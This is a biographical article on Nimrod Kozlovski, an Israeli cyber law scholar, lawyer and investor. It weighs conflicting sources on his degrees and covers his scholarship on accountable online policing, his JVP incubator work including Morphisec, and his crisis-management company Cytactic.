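# Nimrod Kozlovski: Israeli cyber law scholar, lawyer and technology investor

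## Who is Nimrod Kozlovski, and how did he come to cyber law?

Nimrod Kozlovski is an Israeli lawyer, university teacher and technology investor. He specializes in cyber law, which covers computers, networks and data, including computer crime, privacy, electronic evidence and security duties. According to *Dr. Nimrod Kozlovski*, his profile at Tel Aviv University's Bloomberg-Sagol Center for City Leadership, where he lectures, he is a founding partner of Cytactic, which makes products for managing cyberattacks; he earlier led the technology department of the law firm Herzog Fox & Neeman and invested in security start-ups at Jerusalem Venture Partners (JVP).

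Employers and conference organisers wrote most of the public accounts of Kozlovski's career. Their profiles are seldom dated, and they differ on whether he holds a second doctorate, what his academic rank is and how much credit he deserves for a university programme. A smaller set of sources from the time (a dissertation record, a law school's commencement programme and the website of a Yale research project) helps resolve some of these differences.

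### Legal training in Israel

Kozlovski earned an LL.B. (Bachelor of Laws), cum laude, at Tel Aviv University in 1997. This date and those of his other degrees come from *Nimrod Kozlovski*, the profile published by his law firm, Herzog Fox & Neeman. The LL.B. is the first degree in law, and in Israel it leads to practice. Americans now train for practice with a J.D. (Doctor of Jurisprudence), usually after a first degree in another subject, but their law schools once awarded the LL.B. for the same purpose. Stanford Law School's *Class of 2005 Graduation* (2005) traces the school's J.D. back to an LL.B. introduced in 1901.

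Kozlovski has two LL.M.s, or Master of Laws degrees, which are postgraduate law degrees that often have a specialism. He earned the first in 2000, also from Tel Aviv and also cum laude, and Herzog Fox & Neeman gives its subject as "Judging".

According to the firm's profile, Kozlovski also interned for Judge Gabriel Kling at the Tel Aviv District Court, then clerked for Justice Mishael Cheshin, a vice president of the Supreme Court. A clerk is a young lawyer or law graduate who researches points of law for one judge, summarises each side's arguments and helps prepare rulings. Israeli graduates must complete a supervised internship before they can join the bar, and work in a judge's chambers counts towards it. Kozlovski joined the Israel Bar Association in 2001. The profile doesn't date either court post, but such posts usually come between the LL.B. and admission to the bar, which would place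 them in the same few years as his master's degree in judging.

In 2000, a year before Kozlovski joined the bar, the bar's press published his book *The Computer and the Legal Process*. A speaker's biography from SmartCamp, a technology event held in Israel in 2011, also lists articles on privacy law, computer crime, computer search and seizure, and electronic evidence. The last two subjects concern how far police may go when they search a computer and how much a judge may rely on what they find there. He seems to have come to cyber law through procedure and evidence, though no account explains what first drew him to it. He also had some technical background. According to Herzog Fox & Neeman, he served as a captain in the Electronic Warfare unit of the Israel Defense Forces. Electronic warfare is the use of radio and radar signals to find, jam or mislead an enemy. The firm gives no years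 for this either, but most Israelis serve before they go to university.

### Yale and the question of the second doctorate

Kozlovski then moved to Yale University, where he received his second LL.M. in 2002 and a J.S.D. in 2005. The J.S.D., or Doctor of the Science of Law, is a research doctorate that requires a long original dissertation, written under a supervisor. Foreign lawyers who want an academic career commonly take the LL.M. and then the J.S.D. Birnhack, a law professor at Tel Aviv who took both degrees at New York University, spent ten months on the LL.M. and a little over two years on the J.S.D. (Birnhack, 2026). The three years between Kozlovski's degrees fit that pattern.

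In his Yale Law School dissertation, *A Paradigm Shift in Online Policing*, Kozlovski (2005) argued that online policing was shifting from responding to crimes to preventing risks, with private firms taking part. It is cited as a June 2005 dissertation, which confirms the year the law firm gives. His title of "Dr." comes from this degree.

While at Yale he belonged to two research groups. One was the Information Society Project, a centre at Yale Law School that studies how law and new information technology affect each other. Its founder and director is Jack Balkin, a professor of constitutional law. The publisher's page for *Cybercrime* (Balkin, Grimmelmann and colleagues, 2007), a collection Kozlovski helped to edit, lists him as a fellow of the centre. The Yale Information Society Project's *Call for Submissions* announced a conference on his own subject, cybercrime and digital law enforcement,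 for 26–28 March 2004, along with a writing competition run with two law journals. A conference the following year, announced in the centre's *Yale "Global Flow of Information" Conference*, brought together policymakers, lawyers, technologists and activists to discuss globalisation in terms of who promotes and who controls the movement of information. Herzog Fox & Neeman also credits Kozlovski with co-initiating a "Yale-Harvard-MIT Cyber Scholars program".

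The other group was in Yale's computer science department, where he took part in PORTIA, a five-year research project based mainly at Yale and Stanford. Its researchers studied sensitive data, which they defined as data that can harm people if misused. Much of the work was technical. A large part of it was privacy-preserving data mining, which aims to let an organisation find patterns in many records while respecting the rights of the individuals in them. The researchers also worked on protecting people's identities online and on writing privacy rules in a form that a computer can enforce. But they found that people disagreed about what "privacy" meant, so they also set out to build a framework of rights and responsibilities. They started from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, in which the sensitivity of information depends on the setting it comes from as well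 as its content.

A lawyer could be useful in such a project. The PORTIA Project's *People* lists the Yale computer scientist Joan Feigenbaum as a principal investigator and Balkin as a research partner, so Kozlovski's two groups were already connected through senior members. Yale Law School also ran a course on the project's legal side in the spring terms of 2004 and 2005.

The biggest disagreement about his record concerns what he did in the same department. Herzog Fox & Neeman's list of his degrees includes a Yale "PhD (Computer Science), 2005", but higher up on the same page, the firm describes a doctorate in law followed by postdoctoral research in computer science, on "proactive security". Postdoctoral research is a temporary post for someone who already has a doctorate, and it does not lead to a degree.

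Nearly all the other evidence points to the research post. The Bloomberg-Sagol Center for City Leadership and SmartCamp both describe postdoctoral research and no computer science degree, and SmartCamp adds that he did the research "as an associate" of the department. These are profiles again, and could all be based on one text. The PORTIA Project's *Education* is better evidence because it comes from the research project itself. Its list of former members has him as "Postdoc 2005, Yale University". The list records PhDs for dozens of other people, and gives both posts and degrees for those who had a PhD and a postdoc. Jian Zhang, for example, is listed with a Yale PhD in 2005 and a Stanford postdoc in 2006. The PORTIA Project's *Talks* includes Zhang's thesis defense at Yale in June 2005. The only talk it lists for Kozlovski at the department is an April 2005 seminar, suitable for a general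 audience, on the change from law enforcement to "CyberPolicing".

A computer science PhD in 2005 would also have meant a second dissertation in the same year as the first. Whoever compiled the law firm's list probably made a mistake. The list is also imprecise elsewhere, calling the edited book simply "Cyber" and dating it to 2006, while the publisher gives the full title and 2007. Only Yale's register of degrees could settle this, but on this evidence he has one doctorate, in law. His "postdoctoral" work with the computer scientists seems to have overlapped with that doctorate, since the project was already listing his talks in July 2004, eleven months before the date on his dissertation.

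### Teaching in New York and Oxford

He began teaching before he finished his doctorate. New York Law School's *2005 Commencement Program* (2005) lists him among the adjunct faculty for 2004–2005. The school is a private one in Manhattan, separate from New York University. Adjuncts teach part-time and are usually hired for a particular course. His was almost certainly "CyberCrime, CyberTerror and Digital Law Enforcement", which the PORTIA Project lists at the school without a date or a teacher's name. Herzog Fox & Neeman and SmartCamp both call him an adjunct professor there, which is the usual American title for such a post and does not imply a permanent chair.

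Kozlovski attended the first summer school for doctoral students at the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that studies the internet's effects on society, in 2003, and returned to teach at the second in 2004. Some profiles make this connection to Oxford sound larger than it was. Nash's *Summer Doctoral Programme 2004* invited applications from students in any social science for the second school, scheduled for 14 to 31 July 2004. The OII SDP 2004 Blog's *Securitizing the Internet* (2004), a post from 19 July, describes "a very passionate Nimrod Kozlovski" who told the group that the internet had started as a military network and that its foundations did not suit the commerce and mass communication that civilians now used it for. The PORTIA Project lists him as a visiting lecturer for the same session.

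Herzog Fox & Neeman describes him as "a summer Adjunct Lecturer at Oxford University", which is roughly accurate. The Bloomberg-Sagol Center for City Leadership writes that he "researched at Oxford Internet Institute", which could refer to the 2003 summer school, where doctoral students brought their own projects. The dated records show a summer as a student and at least one session as a teacher, but not a longer research post.

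He kept up his ties with Israel during these years. In February 2005 he spoke at the Israeli Internet Association's conference, and two national newspapers, Maariv and Yedioth Ahronoth, ran articles about the talk on 10 February, according to the PORTIA Project's *Media Coverage*. One article was about his case for preventive policing, and the other was about international cooperation against cybercrime and possible sanctions on countries that don't take part.

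### Tel Aviv University

His later teaching, mainly at Tel Aviv University, is harder to date. SmartCamp introduced him in 2011 as a lecturer there in cyberlaw and e-commerce. That introduction must have been written earlier, because it describes a book due in 2006 as forthcoming. If it already listed the university post then, he was teaching at Tel Aviv by about 2006, soon after Yale.

He went on to help set up cyber security studies at the university's business school, though accounts of his role differ. Herzog Fox & Neeman says he "co-launched" the studies, which implies at least one partner. The university's Bloomberg-Sagol Center for City Leadership says he "founded" them. In its conference biography, *Dr. Nimrod Kozlovski*, Chatbot Summit says he "initiated" them within the MBA. None of the three gives a year or names a colleague. The university centre's text is a short speaker's profile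 much like the other two, so its link to the university adds little authority. "Co-launched" is the safest description because it claims the least, and someone who initiated or founded a programme may still have shared the work.

The subjects of his classes are clearer than the credit for them. Chatbot Summit lists classes on the design of information security systems and on internet law and data protection. Universities would normally split these subjects between a law faculty and a computer science department, but the combination follows quite directly from his two groups at Yale. None of these descriptions includes a syllabus.

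He has also taught on an executive MBA, a management degree for people who keep working while they study, connected with the Kellogg School of Management at Northwestern University. Kellogg runs one jointly with Tel Aviv University. The profiles differ on whether he still teaches there. Chatbot Summit says "Previously, he taught", while the Bloomberg-Sagol Center for City Leadership uses the present tense. The centre's text is later, because it describes him as the former head of Herzog's technology department, while the conference biography says he still holds that job. He may have returned to the programme, or one of the profiles may have used the wrong tense.

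Sources differ on Kozlovski's academic title. Herzog Fox & Neeman calls him "a teaching professor", while the Bloomberg-Sagol Center for City Leadership uses both "Lecturer" and "a business school professor" on the same page. In Israeli universities, professor is a formal rank above lecturer and senior lecturer, and a university grants it after reviewing a scholar's research. English-language business biographies use the word for almost anyone who teaches a university class. Nothing in the dated records shows that he holds the formal rank at Tel Aviv. The label "Lecturer" does not prove that he lacks it, since on the page of a leadership course it may only mean that he gives some of the lectures. "Lecturer" is still the better word for him because SmartCamp used it for his university post and it is accurate whatever his rank.

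The centre lists him for a module that teaches mayors cyber crisis management, which means coordinating an organisation's technical, legal, managerial and public response to a serious cyberattack. Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Sagol family set up the centre to help the heads of Israeli cities, "north and south, large and small, Jewish- and Arab-led", provide better services, according to American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *Bloomberg Philanthropies and Sagol Family launch Bloomberg-Sagol Center for City Leadership*. Australian Friends of Tel Aviv University lists crisis management, negotiation and the use of data in decisions among the subjects of the centre's year-long programme for mayors and their senior aides.

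The Bloomberg-Sagol Center for City Leadership's *Crisis Management in the Cyber World* describes the module as covering who takes charge in a crisis, who reports to whom, the steps of a response, prepared communication plans, and ways to give officials from different fields a shared picture of events. The aim is to have all this in place before an attack. The description has no date or reading list. Very little of it is about law, and it is close to what Cytactic sells.

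## What did he argue about policing the internet?

Kozlovski's academic work is also about acting before an attack, but it is mainly about how to control the people who take that action. He thought the usual legal checks did not suit preventive policing online, and that the law should require technology that records what the police do. He developed this argument in a white paper of January 2005, his Yale dissertation of June 2005, and "Designing Accountable Online Policing", a chapter in the 2007 collection *Cybercrime*.

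### From punishing crimes to managing risk

In the abstract of his dissertation, Kozlovski wrote that most Western countries had followed a "professional law-enforcement model" for the last century. This model is reactive: public officers respond to crimes after they happen. He believed that it was being replaced online by proactive policing, in which public bodies and private firms work together to try to prevent offences by monitoring activity and managing risk.

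Under the reactive model, for example, a victim reports that someone has used her password to steal money, and detectives look for the thief. They want a conviction, so they have little reason to study people who have done nothing. Under the proactive model, an email provider notices thousands of failed logins, blocks their source and warns the police and other companies. This succeeds even if nobody ever identifies the culprit, because the aim is security. The proactive model involves constantly measuring and reducing risk across everyone who uses the service, so most of the people being observed are innocent.

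Kozlovski expected this model to spread beyond the internet and gradually become the main form of policing. The abstract gives no reasons for this forecast. One likely reason is that the conditions that favour proactive policing online now exist elsewhere too. Phones, cars and payment cards all leave records, and private companies hold many of them.

The forecast has held up in part. A paper in the series *New Perspectives in Policing* names "intelligence-led policing" and "predictive policing" as the newest approaches that the US federal government was promoting. Both use data to guide ordinary police work, offline as well as online. But the paper also disputes how new this is, describing intelligence-led policing as a return to three elements of the professional model: crime control as the main task, trust in "objective" analysis, and decisions made at the top. The disagreement is partly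 about definitions. Kozlovski defined the professional model by its reaction to crimes, so prevention breaks with it. If the model is defined by central control and scientific method instead, using data to prevent crime only refines it.

The evidence for his claim about private firms is better. *Lex Reformatica* (2026), which draws on work by the legal scholar Hannah Bloch-Wehba, describes how online platforms must report certain terrorist threats to European authorities and keep a broader range of information for later police use. A company's own monitoring can therefore start a criminal case. This is close to the public-private hybrid Kozlovski described, though it serves prosecution as well as security.

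Policing ideas have also moved from the street to the internet, a direction he did not forecast. According to eucrim's *Europol concept paper policing in an online world*, initiatives in Norway, Denmark, Estonia and Poland include online patrols and officers the public can easily reach online. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, describe how central police agencies disrupt online markets for cybercrime services with a strategy from campaigns against the international drug trade.

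### The case against prior authorisation

Kozlovski (2005) made his legal argument in the January white paper, which he presented to his two Yale research groups, PORTIA and the Information Society Project. He began with the premise that a democracy has to balance police power against individual freedom. One common way to do this is prior authorisation, which requires police to get permission, such as a warrant from a judge, before they search or monitor.

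His second premise was that, online, these rules hinder efficient policing and give civil liberties only limited protection. This goes further than the usual complaint that warrants slow the police down.

The dissertation's account of proactive policing helps explain why he might have thought so. A warrant normally requires a reason to suspect a particular person or place, but police who watch a network for early signs of an attack have no suspect yet. In the United States, the main penalty for an illegal search is that prosecutors may be unable to use the evidence at trial, which does little to restrain officers who never planned a prosecution. The constitutional limits on searches bind the government, but they generally leave a company free to monitor its customers on its own initiative.

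Later research gives this premise some support. *Surveillance arbitration in the era of digital policing* (Fussey and Sandhu, 2020) drew on interviews with police about social media intelligence, digital forensics and covert investigations of online child sexual exploitation. Many of the rules predated digital policing and fitted it badly, so officers had to work out for themselves what the rules allowed. Some took them as permission for more surveillance, while others became more cautious because they feared sanctions. Lawmakers could respond, though, by rewriting the rules while still requiring warrants. The caution of some officers also suggests that even badly fitting rules restrain some police.

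Kozlovski's third premise was that accountability had long been part of the daily routine of offline policing, but its methods of audit and control had not carried over properly to computers. Regulators had tried to make up for this with more layers of authorisation, more procedures and indirect reports, which he thought were a poor substitute for direct checks. When officers do their work in one place and account for it in another, "auditing loopholes" become more likely.

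Software could close them, because a program can record a search at the moment an officer makes it. Kozlovski concluded that the law should focus less on permission and more on after-the-fact accountability, which means recording and reviewing what police did so that others can find and punish misuse. His comparison is a little uneven, because he judged warrants by how they worked in practice and logs by how they could work if designed well.

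### Technology to watch the watchers

Kozlovski wanted police technology to have four functions. The most basic was an audit trail, a record of what the system, its programs and each user do, including any connection police make to a private database. Analysis tools would search these records for unusual activity and report possible misuse. Officers would come under much the same kind of monitoring as the public. For example, a program might report a detective who looks up the same woman every night. Outside auditors could connect to the system and run random checks. Finally, the system would automatically produce detailed reports, with sensitive and proprietary information removed.

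He wanted the logs to be tamper-proof, timely and comprehensive. They would expose misuse by individuals and also let investigators reconstruct events, detect intruders and check that nobody had altered the evidence.

Kozlovski also argued that police cannot be accountable for using surveillance software that outsiders cannot inspect. He thought they should disclose its source code, the instructions that programmers write, and restrict disclosure only in limited cases. But source code has limits as evidence. *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article on automated decisions, distinguishes reviewing source code from testing a program as it runs, and explains that testing has a mathematical limit, because no general method can determine how every possible program will behave. The logs Kozlovski proposed would partly make up for this. An auditor could read the code to learn what a tool was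 built to do, then check the log to see what officers did with it.

The white paper also called for changes in the law:

- Legislators would set standards for police records and reports, with disciplinary penalties for anyone who destroys them.
- New rules on evidence and discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant material, would make audits more reliable and easier to use.
- The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the American public a right to request government records, would have fewer exemptions.
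- Someone would argue against the police in court hearings during an investigation. At such hearings the judge often hears only the police, a format that lawyers call *ex parte*.
- People could bring new kinds of legal proceedings over preventive police action that never leads to a prosecution, and over policing by private parties.

The last proposal matters most for proactive policing, because without a prosecution, a defence lawyer has no trial in which to challenge the police. A private company may never appear in a criminal court.

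### An illustration: watching bank accounts

In this illustration, which is not Kozlovski's, a bank with one million customers works with the police to detect account takeovers, in which a criminal obtains a customer's login details and empties the account. The bank's software looks for warning signs, such as a login from a new phone followed by a large payment to a stranger. In one month, criminals take over 500 accounts. The software detects 450 of them but also flags 0.5% of the other customers, or about 5,000 people, so only about one flag in twelve is a real takeover.

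Under a warrant rule, the police must persuade a judge before they open any customer's records. A one-in-twelve chance would probably not be enough, and processing about 5,450 applications a month would take far longer than a thief needs to move the money. Under an audit rule, the police may open every flagged account at once. The system records who opened each account, when, why and what they did next, and an outside auditor reviews the records. The police would probably stop more thefts this way, but they would also look through the finances of about 5,000 innocent people every month.

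| Abuse | Under the warrant rule | Under the audit rule |
|---|---|---|
| An officer looks up a former partner | A judge would refuse, but an officer with direct access may never ask | The log shows the search, after the officer has seen the account |
| Police give a false reason for a search | The judge hears only the police and may believe them | An auditor can compare the reason with the data police had at the time |
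| Police copy more records than they need | The warrant sets a limit, but perhaps nobody checks it | The log shows what they copied |
| The bank freezes honest customers' accounts | No warrant applies, because the police have searched nothing | The log helps only if it also covers the bank |
| Police start monitoring every customer's spending | A judge would refuse without individual suspicion | The log shows the monitoring, but the auditor can object only if some other rule forbids it |

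Monitoring every customer is the hardest case for Kozlovski's proposals. An auditor can use a log to establish what happened, but needs a separate rule to decide whether it should have happened. His proposed standards for auditing and reporting would improve the records, but would not by themselves limit whose accounts the police may open.

### Can later review replace permission?

Later review cannot undo an intrusion, because a court can compensate someone whose messages the police have read but cannot make the officers forget them. Review also depends on a reviewer the police do not control, since a force that audits itself can excuse its own conduct. Even under an honest system, officers may learn to avoid blame more than harm.

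Kozlovski partly answered the question of independence. Outside auditors, random checks, penalties for destroying records and hearings with an opposing side would make it harder for police to judge themselves. The white paper's abstract does not specify who would appoint the auditors, and it does not directly address the intrusion itself. He could have replied that officers who expect an audit will misuse their powers less often, but this would not help the 5,000 bank customers, because the officers who opened their accounts were following the rules.

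He may not have wanted to abolish warrants, however. He wrote about what the law should focus on, and his plan for hearings during an investigation implies that a judge would still make decisions. A suspect who learns of such a hearing could destroy evidence, but a lawyer who keeps the case secret could argue in the suspect's place. Since 2015, the American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has had a panel of outside lawyers it can appoint for a similar purpose.

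Audits also fail when nobody outside the police can see the records. *Whose Tweets are Surveilled for the Police* (2020) describes requests sent to ten American agencies in the summer of 2017 for their search logs from DigitalStakeout, a program for monitoring social media. Several police departments refused, citing an exemption for criminal investigations, and at least two agencies had no records to release. One was Oregon's Department of Justice, which had stopped using the program after a trial. The refusals support Kozlovski's call for fewer exemptions, but they also show how much his system would depend on legislators agreeing to it.

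Other scholars have worked on the same problems since 2005, though the similarities do not show that they drew on Kozlovski. The closest to his technical proposals is *AUDIT* (2018), which concerns surveillance orders in the US federal courts. These orders are often sealed and accompanied by gag orders that stop technology companies from telling the affected users. *AUDIT* proposes using cryptography, the mathematics behind secure codes, to let the public check the process without learning who is under investigation. The audit supplements the judge's order rather than replacing it, which avoids much of the objection to Kozlovski's proposal.

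Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, shared Kozlovski's view that older legal procedures could not cope with automation, though she wrote about automated government decisions more broadly. She argued that programmers change rules when they turn them into code, and that neither the courts nor the public can review the result. Kozlovski wanted more argument between opposing sides, but Citron wanted to replace part of it with an inquisitorial system of quality control, in which officials look for errors themselves.

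*Police Force*, a Jotwell review of legal scholarship on police who hack into devices and install malware, compares these methods to guns. Laws tell officers when they may shoot, review boards and juries judge them afterwards, and police should not have some weapons at all. Kozlovski's audits resemble the review boards. The comparison suggests that online policing also needs rules set in advance and a ban on some tools.

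### Other books and articles

Kozlovski published *The Computer and the Legal Process* (2000), his book for the Israel Bar, before he went to Yale. *Cybercrime: Digital Cops in a Networked Environment* brought his ideas on policing to a wider academic audience. He and Balkin were among its six editors and wrote the introduction together. His chapter is in a part called "New Cops", next to Curtis Karnow's "Counterstrike". Other contributors wrote about wiretapping law, digital evidence and the European convention on cybercrime. The publisher quotes several favourable reviews of the collection as a whole, but none of them assesses his chapter.

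Separately, Kozlovski wrote about copyright with Jonathan Klinger, Uria Yarkoni and Nati Davidi. Their "Fair Use in Israel" is a long chapter in a volume from the campaign group Consumers International, though Herzog Fox & Neeman list it as a book. Fair use lets people use copyright works without permission in some circumstances. Israel had recently added a broad fair use right to its copyright law, and an industry alliance complained in 2009 that it "risks creating gaps in protection".

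Malcolm (2010), in *Access to Knowledge for Consumers*, summarises the team's findings. Israeli courts had ruled inconsistently on fair use, partly because lawmakers had combined American principles with legislation derived from Britain's. Still, the general trend was towards adapting the law to what consumers did. Major Israeli industries relied heavily on reusing content, and investors treated possible infringement as an ordinary business risk. Consumers were willing to pay if paying was easy.

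The Israel Consumer Council supported the study, and Consumers International was campaigning for looser copyright rules, so neither sponsor was neutral. The team's interviews with people in the market are useful evidence of how businesses behaved, but weaker evidence of whether creators lost income. Kozlovski and his co-authors favoured fair use but saw a fault in it, since people normally act first and a court may judge them later. They thought that in copyright, at least, people also needed some guidance in advance, so they recommended adding a list of permitted uses that would not bind the courts.

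## What has he done as a lawyer, investor and founder?

### Two early start-ups

Kozlovski's business career also involved reusing other people's content. According to Herzog Fox & Neeman, he co-founded two start-ups, PLYmedia and Altal Security. PLYmedia made software that placed layers, or "PLYs", on top of online videos. A layer could hold subtitles, an advertisement or a comment in a pop-up bubble. Kaltura, a video company that built PLYmedia's tools into its platform, also listed sign language, voice-over and information about the people and objects on screen as possible layers.

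The layers were meant to help publishers earn more from each video. Globes' *PLYmedia releases online video enrichment program* describes a trial product, ProPLY, that let a publisher link a video to related stories in its archive. In VC Cafe's *Rumoured*, a blog post about a possible $6 million funding round, the Israeli holding company Elron confirms that it invested. Earlier backers included Bill Harris, a former chief executive of PayPal, and Gil Elbaz, who co-founded the company behind Google's AdSense.

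None of these accounts describes Kozlovski's work at PLYmedia. Kaltura names another co-founder, Ben Enosh, as chief executive. It is also unclear what became of the company. Its early tools worked on Flash video, a format that web browsers have since dropped, so they cannot have survived in their original form.

Even less is known about Altal Security. Herzog Fox & Neeman names the company but doesn't give its product, dates or outcome. The firm also says Kozlovski advised other start-ups on internet law, telecommunications regulation and "proactive security", the subject of his postdoctoral research. Altal may have worked on something similar, though this is a guess.

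### Technology law at Herzog Fox & Neeman

Kozlovski joined Herzog Fox & Neeman in 2013 as a senior adviser on internet law, advertising technology and e-commerce. He later became a partner and head of the technology and regulation department. The earliest dated evidence that he held that role is a September 2019 photo caption on CTech, the English-language technology site of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist.

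A short profile on the website Maize lists his practice areas as technology regulation, cyber law, advertising technology, e-commerce and financial technology. Lawyers in these fields often advise on products that are newer than the rules. An advertising company that wants to track people across websites needs to know which countries require consent, and it needs contracts with the sites that supply the data. A payments start-up may need a financial licence. A client that has lost customer records has to find out which regulators to tell, and how soon.

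He gave public talks for the firm on a wide range of business subjects. In August 2020, two weeks after Israel and the United Arab Emirates announced that they would establish relations, he urged Israeli entrepreneurs to look for investors there. In November 2021 he told a New York conference that fast-growing Israeli companies needed better governance, financial planning and transparency. CTech reported both talks, but it had ties to the firm and to the New York event. Calcalist held that event, and CTech had helped Herzog Fox & Neeman run a conference on the dark web in February 2020.

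The legal directory Chambers Global ranked him for information technology and data protection in 2022, and another directory, Who's Who Legal, recommended him every year from 2020 to 2022. Such directories rely heavily on the opinions of clients and other lawyers, so they are better evidence of his reputation than of his results.

It is unclear when he stopped heading the department. The law firm's website lists him as "Of Counsel", a title usually given to lawyers with looser ties to a firm than partners have. That would suit someone who now runs a company, but the same profile says he "recently joined" JVP, so some of its text must be many years old.

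The profile also says he advised "governmental and international security bodies", but doesn't name them or describe the work. Maize calls him a board member of start-ups, also without naming them.

### Investing at JVP Cyber Labs

Kozlovski was a partner in JVP Cyber Labs, JVP's incubator in the southern Israeli city of Beer Sheva. JVP is an Israeli venture capital firm founded in 1993. Such firms buy shares in young companies, expecting a few successes to pay for many failures.

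An incubator gives very young companies money, premises and guidance. In Israel the state chooses private investors to run incubators and then pays much of the cost of the start-ups they select. JVP had to bid for the role with a full business plan, according to *BGU and JVP Launch Cyber Security Incubator* (2014), a TechRepublic article reprinted by Americans for Ben-Gurion University. Cyber Labs became the state programme's first cyber security incubator.

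Under the programme's usual terms at the time, the state covered up to 85% of a start-up's approved budget and the incubator paid the rest in return for shares. A company with a budget of $600,000 could receive $510,000 from the state and $90,000 from the incubator. It would repay the state out of its sales, and if it never sold anything, it would normally owe nothing. TeaserClub's *JVP Cyber Labs*, an entry in an investor database, calls this money "risk-free loans". They are risk-free for the company, but the state can lose its money. It accepts that risk to create companies that private investors might consider too risky.

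Gadi Tirosh, a general partner at JVP, gave TechRepublic two reasons for choosing Beer Sheva for the incubator. The city's Ben-Gurion University had strong research in computer science and cyber security that could lead to inventions. The army also planned to move its technology units to the city, and these could supply trained people who would later need civilian jobs. Erel Margalit, JVP's founder, also wanted to spread high-tech work beyond the usual parts of the country. The incubator opened at the start of 2014 in a technology park beside the campus.

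Kozlovski co-led Cyber Labs, according to Herzog Fox & Neeman. On 17 February, JVP (2014) announced Yoav Tzruya and Kozlovski as Cyber Labs' partners. This is the earliest dated evidence of Kozlovski at JVP, so he probably joined in 2013 or the first weeks of 2014.

His departure is harder to date. Maize's profile describes the job in the past tense, but its heading still calls him a JVP partner. Tzruya appears to have led Cyber Labs for longer, since according to Globes (2018) he handed it over to a successor, Gadi Porat, in April 2018.

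### From Titanium Core to Morphisec

The best-documented investment from Kozlovski's time at JVP began with a competition, the "Cybertition". Thirty-five start-ups sent in business plans, and JVP chose four finalists:

- Dyadic Security, which worked on encryption
- Titanium Core, which protected critical computer systems
- RisklessID, which worked on mobile phone fraud
- Cloud Intact, which managed security for cloud services

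The judges included JVP's own partners and analysts, Israel's Chief Scientist, and executives from GE, Cisco, Microsoft, EMC-RSA and Lockheed Martin.

On 26 February 2014, JVP (2014) announced that Titanium Core had won a $1 million investment and a place in the incubator. The company fitted Tirosh's reasons for choosing Beer Sheva well. One founder, Yuval Elovici, headed the Cyber Security Lab at Ben-Gurion University. The others were Dudu Mimran, a former chief technology officer of Deutsche Telekom's Israeli laboratories, and Mordechai Guri. Mimran promised an "unbreakable security layer", though no security product can guarantee that. Kozlovski praised the team for combining "elite minds from academia and business".

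Titanium Core later changed its name to Morphisec. StartupIM's company database entry, *Morphisec*, lists it as "Formerly Titanium". *From the CyberTech Conference* (Rojkes Dombe, 2015) names Morphisec as the winner of the Cybertition.

Morphisec's main product uses a method called moving target defence. A running program keeps its code and data at particular places in the computer's memory, and many attacks work only if the attacker can predict where a certain piece will be. The software rearranges the memory at random, so an attack written for the usual layout fails. Traditional antivirus software looks for signs of known attacks, whereas this method can stop attacks that nobody has seen before. It helps much less against a criminal who logs in with a stolen password, because that does not depend on the layout of memory.

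The Israel Innovation Authority, which took over the Chief Scientist's incubator programme, counts Morphisec among its successes. It says the company had raised $8.5 million after its first large funding round, including $7 million from that round. The earlier $1.5 million presumably includes the competition award. Neither JVP nor the authority says how much of the award came from the state.

JVP led the $7 million round in October 2015. Other investors included GE Ventures and Deutsche Telekom. Deutsche Telekom's head of IT security told reporters that the product had detected every attack his team tried, with no false alarms. This is useful evidence because his team had tested the product, but his employer was also investing in the company.

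Morphisec then raised $12 million in 2018 and $31 million in 2021, according to StartupIM, which listed 97 employees in September 2026. The company was still posting to its newsroom in late November 2026. Surviving twelve years and raising about $51 million is a good result for an incubator company, although funding reflects investors' confidence rather than profit.

Kozlovski deserves some of the credit, but it is impossible to say how much. He was one of two partners at Cyber Labs when it and a panel of outside judges chose the company. By the 2015 round, Tzruya was speaking for JVP.

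### Cytactic

Kozlovski and Menny Barzilay founded Cytactic in 2022, according to StartupIM's *Cytactic Cyber Management*. The company's press releases usually call Kozlovski "Founder and CEO", but Cytactic's *Our Team* lists Barzilay as "Co-founder & Partner of Professional Services" and a board member.

Cytactic sells software for managing cyber crises. It helps an organisation decide what to do next and who should do it, whereas most security products try to keep attackers out or detect them once they are inside.

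A hypothetical ransomware attack on a chain of clinics shows how this might work. Months beforehand, managers enter their response plans into Cytactic's system, including who may order a shutdown and who must approve a public statement, and then rehearse an attack. When criminals encrypt the patient records and demand a ransom, the system opens the ransomware plan and gives each team its tasks. Security staff isolate the infected servers, lawyers check the deadlines for notifying regulators, and the communications team prepares a message to patients. Executives follow all of this in one place, and the system records each decision for later review. Because the software is an online service, managers may still be able to reach it when their own network is down.

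Cytactic's software uses AI models' predictions about an attack to recommend what to do, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cyberattack crisis readiness startup Cytactic raises $16M in seed funding* (2024). An AI assistant can also carry out parts of the response plan automatically. By January 2026, Cytactic (2026) was advertising AI agents that help with decisions, coordination, communication and learning from an incident afterwards. None of these accounts includes a test of how good the recommendations are, and bad advice in a crisis could lead the clinics to shut down a system that patients need.

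Cytactic raised $16 million in July 2024 in a seed round, usually a start-up's first substantial funding. Evolution Equity Partners led the round, and Yuval Ben-Itzhak, a partner at the firm, sits on Cytactic's board. Cytactic also lists the security entrepreneur Shlomo Kramer as an individual investor.

Cytactic has reported fast growth since then. In December 2025, it appointed Bill Hogan, a veteran sales executive, as chief revenue officer (Cytactic, 2025). The following month it said that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, had tripled in twelve months. It did not give the amount, so the increase doesn't show how large the business is. StartupIM puts its staff at 11 to 50.

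The company also says that the research firm Gartner named it as a sample vendor in a new product category, "cybersecurity incident response management", and that Fortune included it in a list of 50 leading cyber security companies for 2025. A sample vendor is just an example of a company that sells a type of product, so Gartner's label does not rank Cytactic above its competitors. There is firmer evidence that Cytactic has found a way to reach customers, because CrowdStrike, a much larger security company, offers its product through an online marketplace (*Cytactic Cybersecurity Incident Response Platform*).

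### The case for preparing before an attack

Kozlovski said at a Calcalist conference in December 2019 that organisations were badly prepared for cyberattacks. He founded Cytactic, which sells cyberattack preparation, more than two years later, so he did not adopt the view to promote the company, but he was already selling legal advice on the subject.

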